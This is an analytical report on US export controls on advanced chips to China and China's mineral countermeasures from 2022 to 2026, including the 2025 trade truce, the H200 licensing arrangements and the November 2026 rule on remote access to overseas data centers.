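BIS also restricted 24 types of chip-making tool and three types of software, and added 140 organizations to the Entity List. Some Chinese factories had been buying foreign tools that earlier rules did not cover. Because almost every chip factory uses some American equipment, BIS told exporters to suspect that a foreign tool bound for certain listed factories was subject to US export controls if it contained even one chip. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes this kind of reach as forcing other countries to comply in practice.

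In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated Chinese chip production as one concern among several. In 2024 it made hindering China's domestic chip industry one of its two main objectives, along with slowing China's development of advanced AI, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).

### China's counter-measures

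The Chinese government first used its power as a buyer. In May 2023 it announced that Micron's memory chips had failed a cybersecurity review, and it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Micron was a fairly safe target because Samsung, SK hynix and Chinese companies could supply much of the same memory. The US government said the decision had no basis in fact and reportedly asked South Korea to discourage its companies from taking Micron's customers. Micron announced a new investment of about $600 million in its Chinese packaging plant, which suggests the restriction made it more eager to please the Chinese government.

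On July 3, 2023, China announced that it would require export licenses for gallium and germanium, citing national security. The Netherlands had published new restrictions on ASML's machines three days earlier. China produced about 98% of the world's raw gallium and around 60% of its germanium. Chinese officials said the licenses were not aimed at any country, but recorded exports of both metals fell to almost nothing in August while companies waited for permits. Foreign buyers drew on their stocks, and the Pentagon made plans to recover gallium from waste.

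China's response in December 2024 was harsher. A day after BIS announced its controls on memory and tools, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States in principle, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). It also promised stricter reviews of graphite exports to the United States and banned sales of dual-use goods to the American military. China forbade companies in other countries to pass the banned materials on to American buyers, so it now had export controls that applied abroad, as the United States did.

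None of these measures led the United States to lift any chip controls before the end of 2024. They showed that China would respond quickly and could go from requiring licenses to imposing a ban within 17 months.

### Effects on the race

The table shows what happened to each of the four signs of a race after the American restrictions and after the Dutch refusal that the United States sought. These changes may have had other causes.

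| Episode | Effort on AI capability | Self-sufficiency | Coercion | Safety cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2018 | No visible change | Xi renews his call for Chinese "core technologies" | Trump links relief to trade talks | No official AI talks yet |
| Huawei, 2019–20 | No visible change | Huawei invests in suppliers, and the state adds tax breaks | China creates a blacklist and an export control law | No official AI talks yet |
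| EUV machine, 2019 | No visible change | SMIC gets more out of older tools | The US presses the Dutch, and China warns them | No official AI talks yet |
| October 2022 | Large orders for Nvidia chips | Internet companies begin to buy Chinese AI chips | China restricts Micron, gallium and germanium | First official AI talks take place in May 2024 |
| October 2023 | Buyers turn to the weaker H20 | More demand for Huawei's AI chips | China licenses graphite | The same talks go ahead |
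| December 2024 | Companies stockpile memory beforehand | More pressure to make HBM in China | China bans mineral exports | Restrictions follow a November agreement on human control of nuclear weapons |

Coercion changed most clearly, because China's later responses came within days and became more severe. The effect on AI spending is much harder to see because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, so Chinese companies would have wanted far more AI chips in 2023 even if BIS had done nothing.

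### Did the controls cause China's self-sufficiency drive?

The Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before the ZTE ban. In 2014 it published a national chip plan and set up a state investment fund, often called the Big Fund. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, included chips in its ten priority industries and came with a target for China to supply 70% of its own core components and materials by 2025. In 2016 Xi called on technology companies to increase chip production, and 27 leading companies and institutions formed an alliance to do so, according to Fortune.

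People who think China was already determined to build its own chip industry before the controls can also point to electric cars. China set out to dominate that industry too, although nobody was threatening to cut off its supply. On this view, China would have been just as determined without the controls, and would have had better chips and tools in the meantime.

State budgets offer some support for this view. The Big Fund raised money three times:

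| Year | Capital (billion yuan) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 | |
| 2019 | 204 | 47% |
| 2024 | 344 | 69% |

The second round's managers were reportedly already seeking up to 200 billion yuan in March 2018, a month before the ZTE ban, so the round seems not to have begun as a reaction to US action against ZTE and Huawei. The third round is more likely to reflect American controls, though China's chip industry had grown since 2019 and might have received more money without them.

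Chinese policy changed more clearly after Huawei lost its suppliers. In August 2020 the government offered up to ten years without corporate income tax to companies making chips at 28 nanometers or smaller. Its 2021 five-year plan made technological self-reliance a strategic foundation of national development.

The behavior of private buyers is the best evidence that the controls mattered. Before 2018, a Chinese phone maker that chose an inferior domestic chip would have lost customers to rivals that used American ones. The government could fund factories but couldn't make companies want their products, and Fortune judged in 2018 that the chip alliance had not done enough. When Huawei lost access to foreign chips, it had to finance and help Chinese suppliers to stay in the phone business.

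Companies that could still buy from Nvidia also began turning to Chinese suppliers. In August 2023 Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, reportedly ordered 1,600 AI chips from Huawei, worth about $62 million, in case it lost access to Nvidia's. At about the same time, Baidu and three other internet companies reportedly ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. Baidu's orders fit the earlier example of a buyer that expects a moderate chance of a cutoff and so both imports and pays for a substitute. The Huawei order was small, but it gave Huawei a demanding customer that it probably would not have won otherwise.

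The controls explain only part of China's investment in chips. Chinese companies invested more in the chip-making tools and AI processors that the controls covered, but they also greatly expanded production of older chips, which American rules mostly did not restrict.

BIS accepted both explanations in its December 2024 rule. It wrote that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry "for decades", and that China was funding research, factories and toolmakers in response to existing restrictions. BIS had an interest in stressing the first point, because the controls are easier to defend if China's plan predates them.

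The controls probably did little to create the Chinese government's goal of self-sufficiency, but they did much more to get private companies to support it. They also made the dispute harder to end. Bradford and colleagues describe how BIS cited China's drive for self-sufficiency as a reason for new controls, while China saw the controls as containment and pursued self-sufficiency harder in response. This closely resembles Copeland's trade-security spiral. Bradford and her colleagues are still fairly optimistic, because they expect domestic politics and commercial interests in both countries to slow the escalation.

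## Mutual coercion and the trade truce, 2025 to 2026

Through 2024, China's mineral restrictions did not lead the United States to lift any chip controls. But in 2025, a shortage of rare earths became severe enough that American officials began trading concessions on chip controls for minerals.

### Rare earths and the H20

On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced a 34% tariff on Chinese goods, on top of the 20% he had imposed earlier that year over the fentanyl trade. Two days later China matched the new tariff and began to require export licenses for seven rare earths. *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), from China's Ministry of Commerce, listed samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium in most forms, including metals, alloys, oxides and magnets. Dysprosium and terbium matter most to carmakers because they keep a motor's magnets working when it gets hot.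 The rule took effect the day it was issued, so buyers had no time to stock up. The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation and applied the rule to every country, so exports to European and Japanese factories needed licenses too.

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20, its weaker chip for the Chinese market. American officials feared that Chinese buyers might use H20s in a supercomputer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025). Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, then took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use.

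The H20 restriction came five days after the rare earth rule but was probably not a response to it. American officials had been discussing limits on the H20 since January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled leading American ones. China imposed the rare earth rule in response to tariffs. The two measures came from separate disputes, which negotiators later linked.

### Magnets for chips

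Chinese officials took weeks to process the first applications to export rare earths. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it had run out of magnets. By then each country's tariffs on the other's goods had passed 100%.

In Geneva on May 12, the two governments cut those tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days. China also promised to suspend the other countermeasures it had taken since April 2. American officials took this to mean that rare earth exports would resume, and soon accused China of delaying licenses. Chinese officials objected that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had just warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world might break American rules. In late May the US government stopped sales of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane to China.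 At talks in London in June, it agreed to lift these restrictions, and China agreed to speed up the rare earth licenses.

In July the US government also promised Nvidia licenses for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the licenses were part of the trade deal that included rare-earth magnets. Three months earlier, US officials had presented the H20 restriction as a way to keep chips out of Chinese supercomputers. Once the US had traded that restriction for minerals, Chinese officials had reason to think they could use rare earths to bargain over other American security controls too.

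The US government also wanted a share of Nvidia's H20 revenue. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia warned investors that such a demand could lead to lawsuits. The demand's legal basis was doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

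The United States had given up its export control on the H20 to get magnets. China accepted the concession but then discouraged use of the chip. At the end of July, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied existed, and in August officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia left China out of its sales forecast.

### The autumn escalation

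BIS had long struggled with Chinese firms on its Entity List that kept trading through unlisted subsidiaries. On September 29, 2025, it extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* explains. The rule combined listed firms' holdings, so it covered a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another. Thousands of subsidiaries suddenly needed licenses for American goods. BIS could reasonably call this closing a loophole, but the Chinese government, which had held trade talks with American officials in Madrid two weeks earlier, took it as a breach of the truce that had held since Geneva.

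Nexperia was one of the companies affected. The Dutch company makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. In June, according to a later Dutch court ruling, American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to gain an exemption from the coming rule. On September 30 the Dutch government took the power to block the company's decisions, citing poor management and the risk that technology would leave Europe. It denied acting at American request. A court suspended the chief executive, and on October 4 China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged around 70% of its chips. Within weeks Honda was cutting production in North America.

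Few people had thought of Nexperia's products as a chokepoint. They cost a few cents each and other companies make similar ones, but a carmaker needs months to test and approve a replacement. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the carmakers were highly sensitive to the cutoff, though not very vulnerable to it.

On October 9 China announced much broader rare earth rules that resembled American export controls. In *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), China's Ministry of Commerce claimed authority over certain foreign-made magnets, coating materials and parts if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. For example, a $1,000 component containing $1 of Chinese dysprosium would need a Chinese license to go from Germany to the United States. The rules also covered items made abroad from Chinese rare earths using particular rare earth technologies, much as the foreign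 direct product rule covers chips made with American tools. The ministry would in principle refuse licenses to foreign military users, companies on its control lists, and subsidiaries at least 50% owned by those companies, the same threshold that BIS had adopted ten days before.

The notice also applied directly to AI. The ministry would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below or memory with 256 or more layers, and on exports for AI research with potential military uses. Chipmaking tools contain precise motors with rare earth magnets, so China could have delayed parts for ASML's machines or TSMC's factories. Sellers also had to give each buyer a declaration of the Chinese content, which the buyer would pass on with its own products. The declarations and license applications would have given China much better information about who used its minerals and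 for what, an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

China planned to start applying most of its claims over foreign-made goods on December 1. Trump replied on October 10 by threatening an additional 100% tariff and controls on "critical software" from November 1. That left the two governments about three weeks to avoid measures that would do great damage.

### What each side gave up at Busan

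Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed to a one-year truce starting on November 10. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025) adds that the United States dropped its threatened 100% tariff.

| Measure | When it began | What happened to it |
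|---|---|---|
| US rule on affiliates of listed firms | September 29, 2025 | Suspended for a year |
| China's wider rare earth rules | October 9, 2025 | Suspended for a year |
| US 100% tariff | Threatened October 10, 2025 | Dropped |
| US port fees on Chinese ships | October 14, 2025 | Suspended for a year |
| US tariffs over fentanyl | February 2025 | Cut by 10 percentage points |
| China's licenses for seven rare earths | April 2025 | Kept, with easier licenses promised |
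| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | December 2024 | Suspended, except for military users |
| US controls on advanced chips and tools | 2022–2024 | Unchanged |

Most of the measures the two sides gave up were less than six weeks old, and some had never taken effect, so the truce was less generous than it looked. Each government had made a threat and then withdrawn it in exchange for concessions. The older chip controls, which had started much of the dispute, stayed in place.

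As further concessions, China agreed to buy 25 million metric tons of American soybeans a year through 2028, end its investigations of American chip companies and let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume exports. The Dutch government suspended its own order in November, though Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese branches kept fighting over control of the company.

Neither government fully explained its reasons, but each faced losses it could not quickly avoid. American factories had already stopped for lack of magnets, and new refineries would take years to build. China exported far more to the United States than it bought, so it would have lost many sales under a 100% tariff, and the affiliates rule would have cut off firms throughout its economy from American parts and software. Commercial peace theory predicts this kind of settlement, since each side gave way when it had more to lose from a break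 than from a deal. But both governments suspended their measures rather than repealing them, so either could bring them back within days.

The two governments also described the deal differently. The White House said that China would issue general licenses, which cover repeated shipments to a customer, and that this amounted to removing every mineral control imposed since 2023. The Chinese ministry published only a broad statement, according to a comparison by the law firm Baker McKenzie. China kept the April licensing system, so it could still slow deliveries without breaking any public promise.

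### A way to sell the H200

The truce did not cover Nvidia's better chips. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The policy followed both the trade talks and months of lobbying by Nvidia, so it is hard to say how far it was a concession to China. Trump defended the policy as good for American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

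The January 2026 rule made Nvidia send its Taiwanese-made H200s through the United States, because BIS continued to presume denial for chips shipped to China from anywhere else, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. The 25% tariff Nvidia owed on these imports had the same performance thresholds as the export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The government could not tax exports, which had been the problem with the H20 arrangement, but it could tax imports and require Nvidia to import the chips before exporting them to China.

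The tariff on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026 came to about $600 million if customs officials valued the chips at their full sale price. That is a small sum for the US government, but it gave officials a financial reason to keep the trade going, even though they also had a security reason to limit it.

By May the US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, but the Chinese government set limits of its own. In July, officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total.

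About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), while several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. In the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times its price a year earlier. Chinese companies clearly still wanted the chips, and their own government was partly responsible for the shortage.

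On November 17, Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, left these chips out of the company's forecast without explaining why it had stopped shipping them. China's import limits may have left Nvidia with too few deliveries to make. The US government had also become stricter that month, after Nvidia's previous chief executive resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Both could have contributed, but Nvidia's disclosures don't show which mattered more.

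### Why refuse chips that companies need?

The history of the H20 helps explain China's refusal. Nvidia built that chip to comply with American export rules, lost the right to sell it to China in April 2025 and regained it in July. A Chinese company that designed its data centers around the H200 could expect similar interruptions in supply. Its engineers would also write more software for Nvidia's programming system, making a later switch to Huawei's chips slower and more expensive.

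American officials had said openly that they wanted this dependence. In July 2025 Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, a remark that reportedly offended Chinese leaders and contributed to the campaign against the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted Jeffrey Kessler, the official who announced the H200 rule, as saying that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The strategy resembles the one Hirschman described, and a customer that recognizes it may stop buying.

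Chinese companies and the Chinese government also have different interests. A company that buys a Huawei chip helps Huawei improve its next one, which benefits every other Chinese buyer, but only the company that buys it has to use a worse chip today. This can lead the government to block a purchase that a company wants to make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the H200 is worth 30 units more to a company than a Chinese chip for running AI models, and 60 units more for training them, where Chinese chips are further behind. The company would lose 40 units if its supply were cut off, and it thinks there is a 50% chance of that, so its expected loss is 20. Buying the H200 therefore leaves the company 10 units better off for running models and 40 for training them. Each order that goes to a Chinese chipmaker is worth 15 units to the rest of the industry, so a government that weighs the company's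 gain against the industry's would block the purchase for running models and allow it for training.

| Use | Gain from the H200 | Expected loss from a cutoff | Benefit lost to Chinese industry | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running models | 30 | 20 | 15 | Buys | Refuses |
| Training models | 60 | 20 | 15 | Buys | Allows |

This matches what Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July: to use H200s for training and to prefer Chinese processors for running models. It can also explain why China admitted the chips in small batches. A company's first 10,000 H200s go to its most valuable training work, and each further batch adds less. If the chance of a cutoff were 25% instead of 50%, the expected loss would fall to 10 and the government would allow both uses. In this example, China's refusal comes from distrust of the supply as much as from industrial policy, so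 American companies might have sold more chips if the offer had been more reliable.

Refusing the H200 also helped China's bargaining position, because welcoming it would have let the United States ask for something in return and threaten to take the chip away. Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was already saying China was "rejecting" the H200 when BIS issued its rule. In 2025, Chinese negotiators had reportedly asked instead for looser limits on high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies could use imported memory in their own AI processors, whereas imported H200s would replace those processors.

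Refusing also hurt China less than it seems. Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad, buy smuggled ones or use weaker chips that needed no license. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of one such chip, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, with a combined list price above $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 each. If China lets those cards in, its policy will look less like a rejection of American chips than an effort to limit dependence on the ones that are hardest to replace. The H200s in Hong Kong are already on Chinese territory, and Beijing could admit them in an emergency, so the stockpile gives China some protection against the next American restriction, whether or not anyone intended it.

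### Three summits and a shorter truce

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced modest trade agreements, including a Board of Trade to manage selected disputes and a plan for reciprocal tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Most of those cuts were for goods that neither side considers sensitive, such as farm products and holiday decorations (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). At the Washington summit, China also agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The leaders also discussed AI but did not agree to change any chip controls.

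The most important result in Washington was an extension of the truce from November 10, 2026, to January 10, 2027, when it will have lasted fourteen months. According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal" but did not promise one by the new deadline.

The first truce ran for a year and the extension for only two months, which matters to anyone deciding where to build a factory or whose chips to use. Suppose the truce has a 5% chance of collapsing each time it comes up for renewal. The annual chance of collapse is then 5% with one renewal a year, but 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, with six. In the earlier example based on Copeland's numbers, a country should pay for a domestic substitute once the chance of a cutoff exceeds about 19%. Short extensions could therefore encourage both countries to replace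 each other as suppliers, even if every extension goes through.

In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi announced almost nothing new on trade. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) points out that China's official account of the meeting did not mention the truce, rare earths, farm purchases or chip controls. China was on course to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it promised. Its rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 trade war, more than a year after the White House announced that China's rare earth controls were effectively gone.

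Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that China had learned not to fulfill its promises all at once and would fulfill them "step by step". This makes sense as bargaining, because China can't use a shipment as leverage once it has delivered it. But American officials can't easily tell whether China is pacing its deliveries or breaking its word. Slow licensing helped wreck the Geneva arrangement in 2025, and in September 2026 the White House was still asking for shipments to "return to appropriate levels".

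The United States kept adding restrictions during the truce. In October it ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory, according to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In November BIS limited Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad, in a rule that took effect the day the two leaders met in Shenzhen. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

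A week after that threat, on November 24, China eased the pressure by extending the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The suspension had been due to end on November 27. The ban on dual-use exports to American military users remained in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) noted. The new date is 17 days after the truce expires on January 10, so China could see what happens then before deciding whether to restore the ban. Analysts expect Trump and Xi to discuss another extension of the truce at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

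### Restraint or a pause?

Mutual vulnerability restrained both governments in October 2025. Each had announced measures that would have badly damaged the other's industries, and each withdrew them within three weeks. Thirteen months later, neither had brought them back. China also extended the mineral waiver just after a new American chip rule. This is further evidence of restraint, because a year earlier China had answered the affiliates rule with far broader controls of its own.

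But vulnerability had also made the crisis possible. China could threaten chip factories around the world only because they used its rare earths, and the United States could threaten Chinese subsidiaries only because they used American technology. This resembles Gartzke's comparison with the game of chicken. Both governments learned in 2025 that threats work. China won the H20 decision and the suspension of the affiliates rule after restricting rare earths, and the United States won the suspension of the October rules after threatening a 100% tariff.

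Both governments also used the truce to reduce their dependence on each other. On the Asia trip that ended in Busan, Trump signed agreements on critical minerals with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand. The Pentagon had already bought a stake in MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Within a week of the Busan meeting, China had reportedly told state-funded data centers to remove foreign AI chips or cancel orders for them, and it later limited the H200. Governments that expected the truce to last would have had less reason to take these steps.

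Some analysts are more hopeful, including Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing. He thinks working groups and military contacts could make the new stability more durable than the leaders' personal relationship. The Board of Trade might well settle disputes over soybeans or coal. It can do less about chips, because neither government has said what permanent arrangement it would accept, and American policy on chip sales changed direction several times in less than two years.

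The truce therefore limited coercion for a time, but it did nothing to limit AI spending or the effort to become self-sufficient. How long it lasts may depend on which country first replaces the supplies it gets from the other. MP Materials plans to open a much larger magnet factory in 2028. If American manufacturers can get enough magnets without China by then, and Chinese companies still need foreign chips and tools, the United States will have less reason to hold back. China can foresee this, which gives it a reason to use its leverage over minerals sooner.

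## Renting computing power abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without bringing them into China by renting them in another country and connecting over a network, which is called remote access. The rule that the US government released three days before the Shenzhen summit restricts this trade.

Suppose a company in Beijing wants to train a model on 2,000 Nvidia chips that it may not import. A data-center operator in Malaysia buys the chips and rents them out by the hour. The Beijing company sends the operator its training data, runs the training from its own offices and downloads the finished model, a large file of numbers called weights. Until November 2026 this was generally lawful. A Malaysian-owned operator needed no license to buy the chips, and BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS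 Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Some companies went to considerable trouble to use rented chips abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase of hard drives, to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

### How rental differs from a sale

Renting chips to Chinese users creates a stronger chokepoint than selling them, because the operator can cut off a renter by closing the account, while an H200 already in a Chinese data center will keep working for years whatever the US government does next. But a data center abroad is under the host country's law, so the US government has to work through that country or the operator. Much of its influence comes from the operator's need for more American chips later, so it has less influence over an operator with no plans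 to expand.

The effect of a cutoff also depends on its timing. If a company rents chips for six months to train a model, losing them in the third month could set the project back badly. A cutoff after training has finished doesn't affect that model, because the weights are already in China.

Rental also makes it easier to monitor Chinese developers, which Farrell and Newman would call a panopticon effect. An operator knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It can often tell whether the customer is training a model, which keeps many connected chips busy for weeks, or running a finished one, for which demand rises and falls with the number of users. But it usually can't see what the model is for, and the real customer may conceal its identity by renting through a local company.

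The US government doesn't get this information unless operators have to report it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips in August 2026. BIS began this work after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drew attention to the practice. Chinese companies had already been renting for years by then, so the panopticon existed mostly in principle.

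### Earlier attempts at control

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The government would have learned more about rentals without stopping them. But the proposal covered only American companies and their resellers, so a Chinese developer could have rented from an independent Singaporean operator instead. The department had not finalized the proposal when President Biden left office a year later.

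Days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It extended license requirements for advanced chips to almost the whole world. Eighteen allies and partners were largely exempt, while most other countries each received a quota of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H200s, with more available to trusted operators. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced models, unless their developers had published the weights. Its main effect on Chinese renters would have been indirect, since a quota on Malaysia's chips would also have limited the number of chips that Malaysian operators could rent out.

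Chipmakers disliked the rule because it restricted sales to customers with no connection to China. Their American trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), objected that it covered mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". On May 13, 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, BIS said it would withdraw the rule and issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS also warned suppliers that they might need a license if they knew a foreign data center would train models for Chinese weapons programs or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial rental remained legal, and the replacement took another 18 months.

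The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not acted on it by November, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

In mid-2026 BIS issued guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a license to buy advanced chips, just as its parent does. The subsidiary could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian-owned operator.

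### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, shows how hard it can be to tell who controls a data center. It began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, according to the Associated Press's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). In March 2023 all its shares went to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed. By that November her shares had passed to a company owned by a Singaporean businessman. Culper Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when share prices fall), later quoted an employee who said she was "actually still our boss". Megaspeed's assets grew roughly 90-fold in 2024, to almost $3 billion.

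Chinese technology companies may also have helped pay for data centers like these. AsiaOne reports that an Alibaba subsidiary provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed.

American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing restricted chips to Chinese companies. Singapore's government began investigating the company in February 2025, partly over possible false declarations about server purchases. It later found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed a crime. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that Huang left in August 2025.

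The case became a political crisis in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair, and The New York Times identified the woman as Alice Huang and reported that American officials believed she was a Chinese spy. He resigned on November 12. China rejected the spying allegation, and the US attorney general said the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion.

The suspicions about Megaspeed combine two kinds of business. Sending restricted chips into China without a license was already illegal, while renting them to Chinese customers from a data center in Southeast Asia was generally legal. Restricting rentals blocks the lawful business but doesn't necessarily stop anyone who was already willing to smuggle.

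Chinese companies quickly feared that the scandal might lead to a cutoff. By November 12 they were trying to reserve Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, and traders in China had begun to stockpile restricted chips, according to AsiaOne's sources. As trade expectations theory predicts, this fear made Chinese companies hurry to get more computing power before the US government had announced anything.

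### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its rule on November 16, the first policy response to the scandal (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*), although it had been reviewing the rental of computing power since at least August.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone sending advanced chips to a data center in any country needs a license if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The same applies to customers owned from Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The bureau considers applications case by case. If a data center takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator may need the license. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license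 or "face future export restrictions".

Sellers now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even for customers with no connection to China. BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers in these countries will divert chips.

The rule has several exceptions:

- Companies with an American headquarters or parent can receive chips in the five countries without a license if someone reports the shipments, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes as a monthly duty.
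- Data centers need no license to provide computing power for commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social media company shows its users.
- Some shipments that were already on their way had 30 days to arrive.

The recommender exception could be hard to enforce. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, needs chips both to recommend videos and to train language models, and an operator would have to know which task a given set of chips is being used for.

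Morrison Foerster confirms that a "significant" amount is more than 12 million TPP, so a data center can provide up to 757 H200s to Chinese-owned companies without a license. Servers usually hold eight chips each, so the limit is about 95 servers. The 300 servers that the engineers used in Malaysia would have been about three times the limit. Fewer chips are allowed if they are newer, such as 333 of Nvidia's B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

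A small Chinese developer could still rent enough computing power below the limit to match a leading Chinese model of two years ago, though the leading models of 2026 need far more. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H200. The same run would take about 3,690 hours, or five months, on 757 chips.

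A company also cannot get around the limit by spreading one training run over several sites, because BIS adds together data centers that are networked to work as one. Unconnected sites could each stay below 12 million TPP, but they would be of little use for training a large model. They would work well for running one, since each site can serve different users.

Wiley's lawyers think the rule narrows the old opinion without entirely reversing it, though some accounts say it treats remote access itself as an export. BIS controls the chips according to who will use them, which may be why it could act before Congress did. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about whether earlier rentals were legal "contestable", so operators can't be sure that their past contracts are safe.

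BIS also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, tighter controls on chip sales or a lower standing in the American export control system. Malaysia and Singapore now risk American penalties over what Chinese customers do in their data centers.

### Treasury, Commerce and the Chinese response

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules. But officials said in its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted the remote-access rule. According to Stan, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

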